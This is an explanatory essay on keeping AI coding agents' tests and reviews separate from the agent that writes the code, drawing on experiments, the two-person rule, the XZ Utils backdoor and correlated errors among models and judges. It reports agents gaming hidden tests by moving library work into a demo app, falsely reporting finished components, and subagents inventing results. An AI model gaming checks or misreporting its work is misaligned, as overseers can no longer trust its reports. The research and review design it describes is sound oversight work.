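| Test writer | Documents and payments | Room booking | Equipment loans | Overall | False oracles | Extra tokens per run |
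|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The implementer | 77.1% | 84.7% | 93.3% | 85.1% | 0.6% | None |
| Separate, specification only | 84.3% | 94.1% | 93.3% | 90.6% | 1.9% | 67,400 |
| Separate, specification and code together | 91.4% | 96.5% | 93.3% | 93.7% | 1.0% | 76,400 |
| Separate, two phases | 92.9% | 100.0% | 93.3% | 95.4% | 0.7% | 125,900 |
| Separate, two phases, GPT-5.5 | 72.9% | 91.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% | 2.3% | 69,800 |

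Before the runs, Sion and April registered the prediction that the two-phase test writer would catch more faults than the implementer. They checked it with a sign test, which asks of each fault which set of tests caught it more often. The two-phase tests did better on 11 faults, the implementer's tests did better on 1, and the other 34 were ties. If the two were equally good, each of the 12 untied faults would be like a coin toss, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be

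$$2 \times \frac{1 + 12}{2^{12}} \approx 0.006.$$

The result doesn't depend on the service that Sion and April wrote, since the split on the other two was 7 to 0 (p = 0.016). But all seven faults were in the room-booking service. On equipment loans, the implementer and the three separate Sonnet test writers all caught the same 14 of 15 faults in every run. The registered sign test went against GPT-5.5, with the two-phase Sonnet tests doing better on 13 faults and worse on none, but it compares only one pair of models.

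The gain came mostly from details that the implementer had coded correctly but not tested, such as the payment key and the marker that keeps a user's place in a long list. One fault tied the key to the login session, and another did the same to the marker. Over five runs, the implementer's tests caught these two faults 0 times out of 10, and the two-phase tests caught them 6 times out of 10.

Within the two-phase condition, both phases caught the same fault in 186 cases, only the first caught it in 27, and only the second in 7. The first phase also exposed unclear points in the specification. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open in the documents and payments service. The two Sonnet test writers who began without the code asked about two of them, including whether an empty payment key is valid. The implementer and the test writer who saw the code from the start never asked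 about either. The code already contains some answer to such a question, which may make it harder to notice that the specification doesn't.

The experiment is limited because the implementer never produced a faulty program. The faults were planted instead, and they may differ from the mistakes that agents really make. Because the implementer's code was correct, reading it could not mislead anyone, and the test writer who saw the code from the start caught slightly more faults than the one who saw only the specification. The case for hiding the code therefore rests on the work of Huang and colleagues and Charoosaei and colleagues, who used faulty code.

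Extra effort could also explain part of the gain. Each separate test writer used at least 67,000 additional tokens per run, and those that read the code received up to six surviving mutants and could write tests to kill them. Sion and April did not give the implementer the same budget or mutants to improve its own tests, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from separation.

### When the tests are wrong and the program is right

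Sion and April also worked out what would happen if releases depended only on the tests and a single failure blocked a release. All 15 programs were correct, so every block would have been a mistake. The implementer's own tests would have blocked none, and the two-phase tests would have blocked 14.

Some of these blocks came from a defect in the harness, the program that runs the tests. Test writers often write one test function and attach a list of inputs to it. Sion and April's harness called these functions without the inputs, so the tests crashed on every program, including the reference implementation. The defect explained 282 of the 323 tests that had looked invalid. It did not inflate the detection rates, because Sion and April had already excluded any test that failed on the reference. When they ran the same tests properly, the 11 to 1 split became 11 to 0.

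The implementer exposed the problem. In one room-booking run, it replied that the counterexamples were errors in how the harness called the test functions, and it left its code alone. If it had been told to make every test pass, it might have damaged a correct program.

A harness is part of the evidence, so it needs checking too. At the least, it should distinguish tests it could not run from tests the program failed. Running each new test on a program known to be correct would also expose this kind of defect, but a company building something new rarely has such a program. The company has to rely on the implementer's objections, and the implementer can't rule on them itself, since it could dismiss a real fault in the same way. Sion and April leave those disputes to the human.

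Even with the repaired harness, the two-phase tests still blocked 8 of the 15 correct programs, although only 0.7% of the tests were false oracles. A small error rate matters when any one failure blocks the release. If each of 100 tests independently had a 0.7% chance of being a false oracle, the probability of at least one false oracle would be $1 - 0.993^{100}$, or about 50%.

Most of the false oracles required something that the specification left open. One kind required the service to accept passwords containing characters that can't be encoded. The reference implementation happened to accept them, so even comparison with it didn't flag these tests, and they blocked two correct programs. There were no faulty programs, so it is unknown whether the gate would have stopped one.

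### Other comparisons of separate and self-written tests

Hamdi and colleagues studied harder programming tasks, on which agents did make mistakes. The 17 tasks involve finite element analysis, which engineers use to calculate how structures bend, stretch or vibrate. They examined 249 runs in which an agent working alone submitted a faulty program after checking it. In 73.1% of these runs the checks left out relevant cases, and in 28.5% the code and the results expected by the checks shared an error or an unchecked assumption. In one such run, Kimi K3 misinterpreted a property of a material in both its code and its tests, so its tests passed while the program failed four of the five benchmark checks.

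This is more direct evidence of shared misreadings than the hidden-test studies provide. But the classification is uncertain because language models did it and the three initial judges agreed completely on only 104 of the 249 runs.

Hamdi and colleagues then split the work between a coder and a tester. The tester could run the compiled program but not read its source, and only the tester could submit it. In one task, the coder's first program matched a known solution almost exactly, but 7 of the tester's 15 tests failed when it tried other loads and shapes. The coder corrected one formula, and 4 tests still failed. The tester then shifted the object's whole boundary, which should have moved the inside by the same amount but didn't. This led the coder to find a second wrong formula, and the third version passed every test and the benchmark.

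With GPT-6 Astra as coder and Claude Fable 5.1 as tester, 79 of 85 attempts (93%) succeeded, compared with 82% when Astra wrote the code alone in one pass. With the roles reversed, Fable's success rate rose only from 87% to 88%, but its results became more consistent, with the chance of three successes in a row rising from 79% to 85%.

These figures don't isolate the effect of a separate tester, because the coder in a pair could run and revise its code and the models working alone could not. Hamdi and colleagues describe the pairing as exploratory and call for a comparison at equal computing budgets. Their tester also had more freedom than Sion and April allow, since it could rewrite its tests and suggest corrections.

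Skill at coding was a poor predictor of skill at testing. When models had to write tests that accept a correct program and reject faulty ones, Astra's tests succeeded 83% of the time and Fable's only 50%, although Fable was the best coder of the 15 models. Even so, the more successful pair had Fable as the tester. Fable may have done better in that pair because it could run the program and revise its tests.

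In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents solve more problems when they write their own tests. Using 500 bug-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified, they asked two models to write new test files and two others not to. The number of tasks solved did not change significantly for any of the four. GPT-5.2 solved 359 tasks either way. Without new test files, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 13 fewer tasks and used about half as many input tokens. The true effect on its solve rate could be anywhere from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2.

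Chen and colleagues did not try a separate test writer, so their result can't show that one would do better. They also found that the test files contained many more statements that print a value than statements that check one. When Claude Opus 4.5 wrote tests for a task it went on to solve, the tests contained an average of 20 such prints and 5 checks. Printing a value can help an agent understand a program, but a print statement doesn't specify the correct value, so running it again later doesn't tell anyone else whether the program is right.

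### Building to tests the implementer cannot read

An implementer that can't read the tests can still tailor its work to them if it can see the results. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked two coding agents, running Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, to rebuild an interactive data table as a library, a reusable component that other programs can call. The 222 hidden tests operated the table through a small demonstration app. In 12 of the 18 runs, the agent could run the tests and see each test's name and result, but not its code.

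The six agents without access built genuine but unfinished libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. Of the 12 with access, one never ran the tests and passed 161. The other 11 passed 221 or 222, but in 7 of them the demonstration app did some of the library's work itself. Ma and colleagues confirmed this by disabling parts of the library. In one GPT-5.5 run, they disabled the library's code for resizing columns, and all 29 resizing tests still passed. When they did the same in a Claude run whose app relied on the library, 12 of the 29 failed.

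The tests were accurate, and every agent was told to build reusable parts. But no test checked where the code was, so an app could score just as well without using its library. The contract could have required the app to work only through the library, and a test writer could have checked this by disabling the library, as Ma and colleagues did. Reading the code would have worked too. In one run, the agent reported a finished set of standalone components but had put everything in a single 1,758-line file and built no library.

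## Keeping the reviewer apart from the author

A test can show that a program gives the right answer in a particular case, while a reviewer who reads the work can ask whether the author chose a sensible approach, kept to the task, and described the result accurately. In the payments service, a reviewer might ask why the code compares times and amounts to spot a retry when every payment already has an order number. She might notice that a change described as a fix for retries also alters who can issue refunds. If the author reports that every test passed, the reviewer can ask which version the author tested.

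Agents' reports on their own work need independent review. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) describes four coding agents that were given the same file of rules. One added a requirement and still reported success, although its pass rate on the hidden tests fell by a third. The other three agents' pass rates fell by less than 2.5 percentage points.

### The two-person rule

Most software teams keep a main copy of their code and build releases from it. An author proposes a change in a pull request, which shows every line the change would add or remove. Merging the pull request adds the change to the main copy. Under the two-person rule, nobody can take a change through all these steps alone.

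SLSA is a framework of security levels for producing software. At Level 4, SLSA's *Source* requires two trusted people to review every change to protected branches, the copies of the code that the organisation guards. This is meant to stop one person from making a change that subverts what the organisation intended. SLSA's older *Source requirements* allows the two people to be the author and a different reviewer, if both are trusted.

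Account permissions can enforce the separation between author and reviewer. The author's account can propose and revise a change but can't approve or merge it. The reviewer's account can read the change, run it, comment on it, and approve or reject it, but can't edit it. With AI agents, permissions are safer than instructions, since the agents in Matter's experiments often broke written rules.

The order of events matters too, because an author could get one version approved and then replace it with another. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved* recommends a setting that cancels existing approvals whenever new code arrives. A reviewer could also edit the change and then approve her own edit. GitHub's *About protected branches* describes an optional setting that prevents this by requiring approval from someone other than the person who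 uploaded the latest version. All these settings compare accounts, so they offer no protection when one party controls both the author's and the reviewer's accounts.

An automated reviewer can also fail without anyone noticing. In *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents*, Xu and Chen (2026) had an agent from one provider review the work of an agent from another. The reviewer had restricted permissions and could only advise. It raised a material problem in 8 of 20 pieces of work, though with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from 19% to 64%. Xu and Chen also found that the review system had recorded a success when the reviewer received only part of the work, and had counted a review as complete when the reviewing program ended in an error but left a properly formatted verdict. If approval depends on such a system, a failed review has to be treated as if it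 never took place.

### When the reviewer rewrites the work

A reviewer who corrects an error becomes a second author, and nobody else has checked her correction. For the same reason, Sion and April don't let their test writer repair code. This separation can seem wasteful when the error is small, such as a plus sign that should be a minus, because the reviewer could fix it faster than she could explain it.

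LeadDev's *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026) reported on an experiment in which a reviewer with this power did more harm than good. The underlying study, *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), used 116 medium and hard programming problems from LiveCodeBench, all published after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's Codex, each wrote solutions, then reviewed its own and the other model's.

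The reviewer saw the problem and the draft but couldn't run the code. It had to return a complete program, either the draft unchanged or a corrected version. The returned program counted as correct if it passed hidden tests.

| Author | Reviewer | Passed | Failures fixed | Correct solutions broken | Cost per task | Time per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | None | 91.4% | – | – | $0.23 | 86 s |
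| Claude | Claude | 91.4% | 3 | 3 | $0.39 | 136 s |
| Claude | Codex | 82.8% | 3 | 13 | $0.38 | 118 s |
| Codex | None | 71.6% | – | – | $0.19 | 39 s |
| Codex | Codex | 84.5% | 21 | 6 | $0.31 | 68 s |
| Codex | Claude | 89.7% | 26 | 5 | $0.44 | 112 s |

Codex lowered Claude's pass rate from 91.4% to 82.8% by fixing 3 failures and breaking 13 correct solutions. A sign test on that split gives a p-value of about 0.021, or 0.046 after Xiang and colleagues adjusted for the number of comparisons they made. The difference between the two mixed pairs, 82.8% and 89.7%, could easily be due to chance.

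Part of the explanation is that Claude left little to fix. Let $p$ be the share of drafts that are correct, $f$ the share of wrong drafts that the reviewer fixes, and $b$ the share of correct drafts that it breaks. Review then changes the pass rate by

$$f(1-p) - bp,$$

so it helps only if $f/b$ is greater than $p/(1-p)$. Claude got 106 problems right and 10 wrong, so a reviewer had to be at least 10.6 times as likely to fix a wrong draft as to break a correct one. Codex fixed 30% of the wrong drafts and broke 12% of the correct ones, a ratio of about 2.4. Codex's own drafts required a ratio of only 2.5, and Claude's reviews of them achieved about 13. The better the author is, the more careful a reviewer with editing rights has to be.

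Xiang and colleagues also read some of the cases. In one, Codex threw out Claude's working method for calculating medians and wrote a different one that failed. The helpful reviews they read tended to repair one detail and keep the rest of the draft. The researchers did not count how often each reviewer rewrote a program, so this pattern is only suggestive. In one of the fixes, Claude left the program's logic unchanged and removed formatting marks that had stopped the evaluator from reading the solution.

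If Codex had only been able to comment, the 13 correct programs would have been intact after the review, although Claude might then have broken some of them by following bad advice. Removing the reviewer's ability to edit doesn't improve its advice. In *Adversarial Review* (2026), a reviewer commented on the code and the author revised it once. The pass rate on LiveCodeBench problems was 77%, which was not a clear improvement over no review. With two independent reviewers, the pass rate was 75%.

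Neither mixed pair was worth the money if Claude could be the author. Claude alone passed more problems than Codex with Claude as its reviewer, at about half the cost. If the author had to be Codex, each additional correct program cost about $1.40 with Claude as the reviewer and $0.95 with Codex reviewing itself. Self-review also produced 15 of the 21 additional passes that Codex gained from Claude's review, so a second look, rather than a different reviewer, may account for much of the benefit.

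Xiang told LeadDev that the reviewer should always be the more capable model, and compared Codex reviewing Claude to a junior engineer rewriting a principal engineer's code. But the experiment had only two models, so it can't separate general ability from skill at reviewing. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) found in *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* that a reviewer's size did not consistently predict how well it judged other agents' patches. Evidence from running the code helped more. When given the official test results, five of six reviewers caught more bad patches and rejected fewer good ones. This is a best case, because a developer working on a new problem has no official tests. Ability is also not the only consideration in choosing a reviewer. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), three GPT models accepted far more of their own wrong programs than of other models'.

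The contest problems were also simpler to review than most real changes, because each solution was a single file with no existing codebase to fit into. Suzhen Zhong, a researcher at Queen's University in Canada who studies code review by agents, told LeadDev that projects differ in their aims, complexity and review culture, which makes it hard to predict from one benchmark what will happen in practice.

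### Reviewing research that runs correctly

For some work, no test can settle whether the result is good. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 in model credits and access to specialised chips for experiments. Each original paper's lead author then reviewed the agent's paper as if it were a conference submission.

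The agents did all the engineering. They fixed faults on rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote code to reproduce their results. People stepped in only to repair a bug in the software around the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 1 and 2 out of 6.

One question was how to build a detector that warns when a model for tabular data becomes less accurate on new data. The agent tried several signals from inside the model, found none that beat simpler methods, and concluded that no such signal could. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the agent's paper, called that step "a huge leap". He also recognised that the method the agent recommended instead was close to earlier published work, and noticed that the paper described it in two incompatible ways. The agent claimed that its method beat two existing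 detectors, but had compared them only on artificial data. On real data, its method's score dropped from 0.76 to 0.60, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5.

The other question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as formality, and then measured the trait mainly by counting typical words. David Africa, the reviewer, pointed out that this could be circular. He also objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked its five traits, and that the results did not extend to a larger set of ten. These concerns would not have come up in ordinary software testing, because the code did what the agent intended.

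The agents did not hide the weaknesses, and Nguyen praised how honestly his paper described its limitations. Each agent could send its draft to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the finished paper. The AI reviewer raised many of the same objections as the human experts and never recommended acceptance, even after many rounds of revision.

The human reviewers were better than the AI reviewers at judging which faults mattered. The AI reviewers listed the hand-picked data among many minor complaints, and usually rated a paper a weak reject when the experts thought it was nowhere near acceptable. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again with a new approach, although both finished with more than half of their model credits unspent. Both agents cited an outside reviewing tool's recommendation to accept early drafts in their final reports, even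 though the other reviews were much harsher.

A separate reviewer can find the right problem and still change very little if the author decides what to do about it. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions contributed to this, because the agents had to deliver a paper and could not report that they had no good answer. Checking worked better on plain facts. The logs contained five cases in which a subordinate agent invented or misreported a result, and the coordinating agent, which was told to double-check such work, caught all five.

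The study covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and each had already answered the same question in a different way, which could have made them harsher. The AI reviewers never saw a good paper, so their rejections don't show that they could recognise one.

### Reviewing when output doubles

Kirgis and colleagues' reviewers had spent months on the questions they were judging. Few companies can give every change that much attention, especially when AI tools increase the number of changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year.

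The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, active developers were opening an average of 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the figure for early 2025. The company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share that received an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

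In early 2025, human reviewers left written comments on about 39 of every 100 pull requests. By April 2026, there were about 310 pull requests for every 100 in early 2025, and reviewers commented on about 65 of them. The number without a comment therefore rose from about 61 to 245. The median pull request also grew from 35 to 61 lines. A reviewer who approves without comment may have read the change carefully and found nothing wrong, but reviewers had less time to do that than before.

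Human review did not keep up with the doubled output, though it is harder to tell whether quality suffered. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. The merge rate is weak evidence of quality because it measures how often changes are accepted, not whether anyone examined them. If reviewers approved everything unread, the rate would be close to 100%.

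Reverts are better evidence because they undo changes the team has already merged, often ones that broke something. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly over the period. In the week after merging an AI-written change, authors were somewhat more likely to open a bug fix, but the likelihood of opening a new feature rose by almost the same amount. If weaker review had let through many changes that broke things quickly and visibly, reverts and fixes should have risen faster than other work. He and colleagues conclude that quality did not drop suddenly.

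The number of faults can rise even if the revert rate stays flat. If developers revert 1 change in 100, tripling the number of changes triples the number of reverts. He and colleagues estimate that, at the level of AI use in April 2026, each developer opened 1.8 times as many pull requests as they would have without AI, including 1.4 times as many reverts and 2.6 times as many bug fixes. Without the company's records of reported bugs, they couldn't tell whether the additional fixes repaired old faults or new ones.

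Reverts also don't capture faults that nobody has noticed. A payments service that charges customers twice only when a connection drops could run for months before enough of them complained. Reverts don't capture code that works but is hard to maintain, either. And this was one company, with many new codebases and no limit on its spending on AI tools, so others may have a different experience.

The company avoided a growing backlog mainly by sending a smaller share of its changes through careful human review. That review did not get faster. In 2026, the slowest tenth of merged pull requests with written human comments took more than about 73 hours from first commit to merge, up from about 63 hours before AI use rose sharply.

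He et al. recommend setting targets for the amount and thoroughness of human review, deciding in advance which changes can go without it, and tracking the code that no human reads. Sion and April would have people review the Verification Contract instead of the code, because the contract's length depends on the number of requirements and risks rather than the size of the program. That would save a lot of reading, but nobody would notice a shortcut in the code that the contract did not anticipate, like the ones in Ma et al.'s experiment.

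### One contributor in three roles

When reviewers are scarce, one person can hold several roles. XZ Utils is a set of free data compression tools that most versions of the Linux operating system include. A volunteer, Lasse Collin, had maintained it largely alone for years and had little time to do so. In 2021 a contributor using the name Jia Tan began sending useful changes, and other accounts later pressed Collin to take on another maintainer. By 2023, Jia Tan was writing changes, reviewing and merging them, and publishing releases.

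In February and March 2024, Jia Tan published two versions containing a backdoor, a hidden way for an attacker to take control of affected machines. Jia Tan could merge the changes without a second person's approval. Jia Tan also prepared the release packages, which contained a component missing from the public code, so a volunteer who read all the public code would still have missed part of the attack.

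Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, discovered the backdoor in late March 2024 while investigating why remote logins on his test machine took about half a second too long. By then the backdoor had reached mostly test versions of Linux.

Under a two-person rule, Jia Tan would have needed someone else's approval for each change. If another person had built the releases from the public code, they would not have included the component that was missing from that code. But Jia Tan had spent more than two years earning Collin's trust, and Collin might well have approved the changes. The attacker could also have used a second account to become the other trusted reviewer.

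## Why separate checkers can still make the same mistakes

Two separate reviewers can still approve the same faulty change, because they may overlook the same things. Suppose each misses 5% of the faults in a payments service. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that both miss a given fault is 0.05 × 0.05, or 1 in 400.

That multiplication only works if the second checker is no more likely than usual to miss a fault that the first one missed. But some faults are harder to notice than others. Almost anyone would spot a payment button that does nothing, while many people would overlook a double charge that happens only when a connection drops. If the first checker missed a fault, it was probably one of the hard ones, so the second checker's chance of missing it is probably higher than 5%.

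### Hard cases are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how large this effect is. They considered developers who separately write programs to the same specification. Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a randomly chosen developer's program fails on input $x$. If we pick two developers at random and keep them apart, their failures on that one input are independent, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over all the inputs that users send gives

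$$\Pr[\text{both fail}] = \mathbb{E}[\theta^2] = (\mathbb{E}[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term on the right is the naive answer. The second is the variance of $\theta$, which measures how much the difficulty changes from one input to another. It is zero if every input is equally hard and positive otherwise. Under these assumptions, two separate developers never do better on average than the naive answer implies, and almost always do worse.

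Suppose 10% of inputs are hard, each developer has a $\theta = 0.5$ chance of failing on a hard input, and nobody fails on the rest. Each developer then fails on 5% of inputs. Both fail on $0.1 \times 0.5^2 = 2.5\%$, which is ten times the 0.25% expected if their failures were independent. The formula gives the same answer, since the squared mean (0.0025) and the variance (0.0225) add up to 0.025. The second developer is therefore wrong on half of the inputs where the first is wrong. The same arithmetic works for checkers if $x$ is a fault and $\theta(x)$ is the chance that a checker misses it.

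This example shows a correlated failure, meaning that two parties go wrong on the same cases more often than they would if their errors were independent. The correlation comes entirely from the uneven difficulty of the inputs, with no copying or communication between the parties. Even very reliable developers can have correlated failures. Eckhardt and Lee point out that a low failure rate doesn't imply independence, because independence depends on how the failures are spread over the inputs.

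They also calculated the failure rate when several programs run side by side and the majority answer is used. They had no data on real difficulty, so they made up a plausible distribution in which a single program fails on about 2 inputs in 10,000. Five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion if they failed independently, but with the made-up distribution it would take seventeen.

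The formula assumes that both developers come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to teams that use different methods, for which different inputs may be hard. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the failure chances under the two methods, the variance becomes a covariance:

$$\Pr[\text{both fail}] = \mathbb{E}[\theta_A]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_B] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A, \theta_B).$$

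The covariance can also be negative. If each method finds a different tenth of the inputs hard, with no overlap, each team still fails 5% of the time, but the two never fail together. Littlewood notes in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* that forced diversity can, in theory, make joint failures rarer than they would be if the teams failed independently. A different checker is therefore valuable to the extent that it finds different inputs hard.

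### Twenty-seven programs and a million inputs

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson (1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Running several such programs and taking a majority vote is called N-version programming, and engineers were already using two-program versions of it in an Airbus and on Swedish railways.

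Knight and Leveson had students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, write 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to read simulated radar echoes and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Knight and Leveson had rewritten the specification after an earlier experiment exposed ambiguities in it. Each program had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that testing wouldn't remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program that had been through several million tests.

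Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, including six that never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, when their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such cases if the failures were independent. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Writing the programs in different places did little to prevent shared failures. One program from Irvine failed on only 97 inputs, and one from Virginia failed on 94 of those. The Virginia program failed on about 0.2% of all inputs, so we would expect fewer than one shared failure if the two programs failed independently.

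About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program. Four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives the same answer in exact arithmetic but not always on a computer that rounds. More than one student checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero, and forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. Knight and Leveson didn't blame any of the shared faults on the specification. The students had misunderstood the same parts of numerical analysis and geometry, and working separately could not correct that.

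The experiment used a single problem, the programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and most of the students had less than a year of programming experience outside their degrees. But the most experienced real-time programmer in the group wrote a program with several of the shared faults.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at UCLA, and three of his former students objected strongly. They blamed the student programmers' "casual programming process," argued that 200 acceptance tests were far too few, and said that a disciplined process would have removed most of the faults. They also had a competing result from a UCLA team that had written six programs in six languages. Of the 82 faults the team removed before acceptance, only one pair was identical.

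In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the UCLA team had counted the wrong thing. Two programs can fail on the same input because of faults that look completely different and sit in different parts of the code. Testing independence requires running the programs and counting joint failures, and they found no evidence in the published papers that the UCLA team had done so. They added that their own programs failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that had published failure rates.

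This is one side's account of the argument, but a later experiment supports it. A team led by NASA had 20 programs written at four universities, using a method close to the one UCLA recommended, and ran them on 921,000 inputs. According to Knight and Leveson, the group that analysed the results included one of their critics, John Kelly, and also rejected the assumption that the programs failed independently.

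One objection applies more strongly to checking than it did to voting. Mark Joseph, another of the critics, argued that a joint failure does harm only if the programs give similar wrong answers, because otherwise the voter can detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which has to keep working has still failed if no majority gives the right answer. That's true of an aircraft in flight, but a company deciding whether to release a payments service can stop and investigate when two parties disagree. The most dangerous errors for the company are therefore the ones on which both parties agree.

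Using several programs still helped in the experiment. On average a single program failed on 0.0007 of the inputs, while a majority vote among three failed on 0.00004, about 17 times better. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed on roughly 0.000001. *Modeling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) reaches a similar view of the field as a whole, that diversity clearly brings some gain but it is hard to say how much in any particular system. The problem is worst for life-critical software. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) argues that no experiment could justify assuming independence for extremely reliable software.

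### Language models that agree on wrong answers

High cost kept N-version programming mostly within safety-critical work. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that people have started experimenting with it again now that language models can write programs cheaply. Having one model check another is also cheap, so it matters whether models make the same mistakes.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. It used the published answers of 71 models on Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with four-option questions, and of 349 models on a Hugging Face leaderboard where most questions have ten options. When both models in a pair were wrong on Helm, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On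 the Hugging Face questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

This measure adds to Eckhardt and Lee's formula, which counts joint failures whether or not the wrong answers match. In the earlier example, both parties were wrong on 2.5% of inputs. If they gave the same wrong answer on 60% of those, comparing their answers would expose the other 40%, and 1.5% of all inputs would pass with both parties in agreement. The 60% comes from multiple-choice questions, though, and the figure may be lower for programs, because there are many more ways to get a program wrong than to pick a wrong option from three.

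Buying models from different companies was only a partial remedy for shared errors. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on their errors about 2 percentage points more than other pairs did. If both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, they agreed about 13 points more. On the Hugging Face data, agreement was about 7 points higher for pairs from the same company, 8 points higher for pairs with the same architecture and 5 points higher for more accurate pairs. One pair from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, gave the same answer on 99.87% of the Helm questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

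Picking at random is a weak baseline, because question writers try to make some wrong options tempting, and people would probably choose the same ones. Errors in the answer key could also produce part of the pattern, since accurate models would agree on the right answer and all be marked wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure called CAPA that corrects for the agreement we would expect from accuracy alone. Two models that are nearly always right will agree nearly always, and that tells us little about their mistakes. CAPA is

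$$\kappa_p = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. Both use the probabilities that the models give to each option, so two models that are torn between the same options count as similar even if their top choices differ.

Suppose, for simplicity, that we count only the final answers of two models that each get 90% of four-option questions right. If the models were independent, they would both be right 81% of the time and give the same wrong answer 0.33% of the time, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is about 0.813. If they agree on 90% of the questions, $\kappa_p$ is $(0.9 - 0.813)/(1 - 0.813)$, or about 0.46. Independent models would score 0, and models that always gave identical answers with full confidence would score 1.

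Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty probably doesn't explain the trend. If it has continued, the best available checker for a strong model's work is also likely to make many of the same mistakes. But both studies used models that are now well over a year old, and neither looked at faults in software.

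### Judges that favour their own answers

A model that grades another can mark their shared mistakes as correct. Suppose a judge model answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, and the model it grades answers 60 of those 80 correctly. Both are wrong on the other 20 and give the same wrong answer on 12 of them. If the judge accepts only answers that match its own, it will accept the 60 right answers and the 12 shared wrong ones, for a score of 72%, which is 12 points too high. If the two swap roles, the weaker judge also gives the stronger model 72%, which is 8 points too low.

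In the Helm data, Kim and colleagues found that judge models overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones. The overrating was often especially large for models from the judge's own company. A judge can therefore favour related models without detecting which model wrote an answer, because it makes the same errors they do.

Liu et al. and Panickssery et al. reported in 2024 that models favour their own output, and some leaderboards responded by leaving the judge out of the ranking. Goel et al. tested whether that is enough to prevent bias. They had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models as right or wrong without an answer key, and measured each model's accuracy using multiple-choice versions of the same questions. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as right and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although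 the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% against 41%).

The bias extended beyond the judge's own model family. All nine judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes similar to their own. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across the judges, and it tended to be weaker for the larger ones. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown causation, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to its judge without also changing what it can do.

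The evidence is weaker for software. Shared mistakes could explain why the three GPT models in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* were so lenient towards their own wrong programs, but those programs may also have been harder to recognise as wrong. Running the code gives a checker evidence that doesn't depend on its own assumptions, so a checker that can run programs should be less prone to this bias than one that only reads them.

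### Whether a different model makes a better checker

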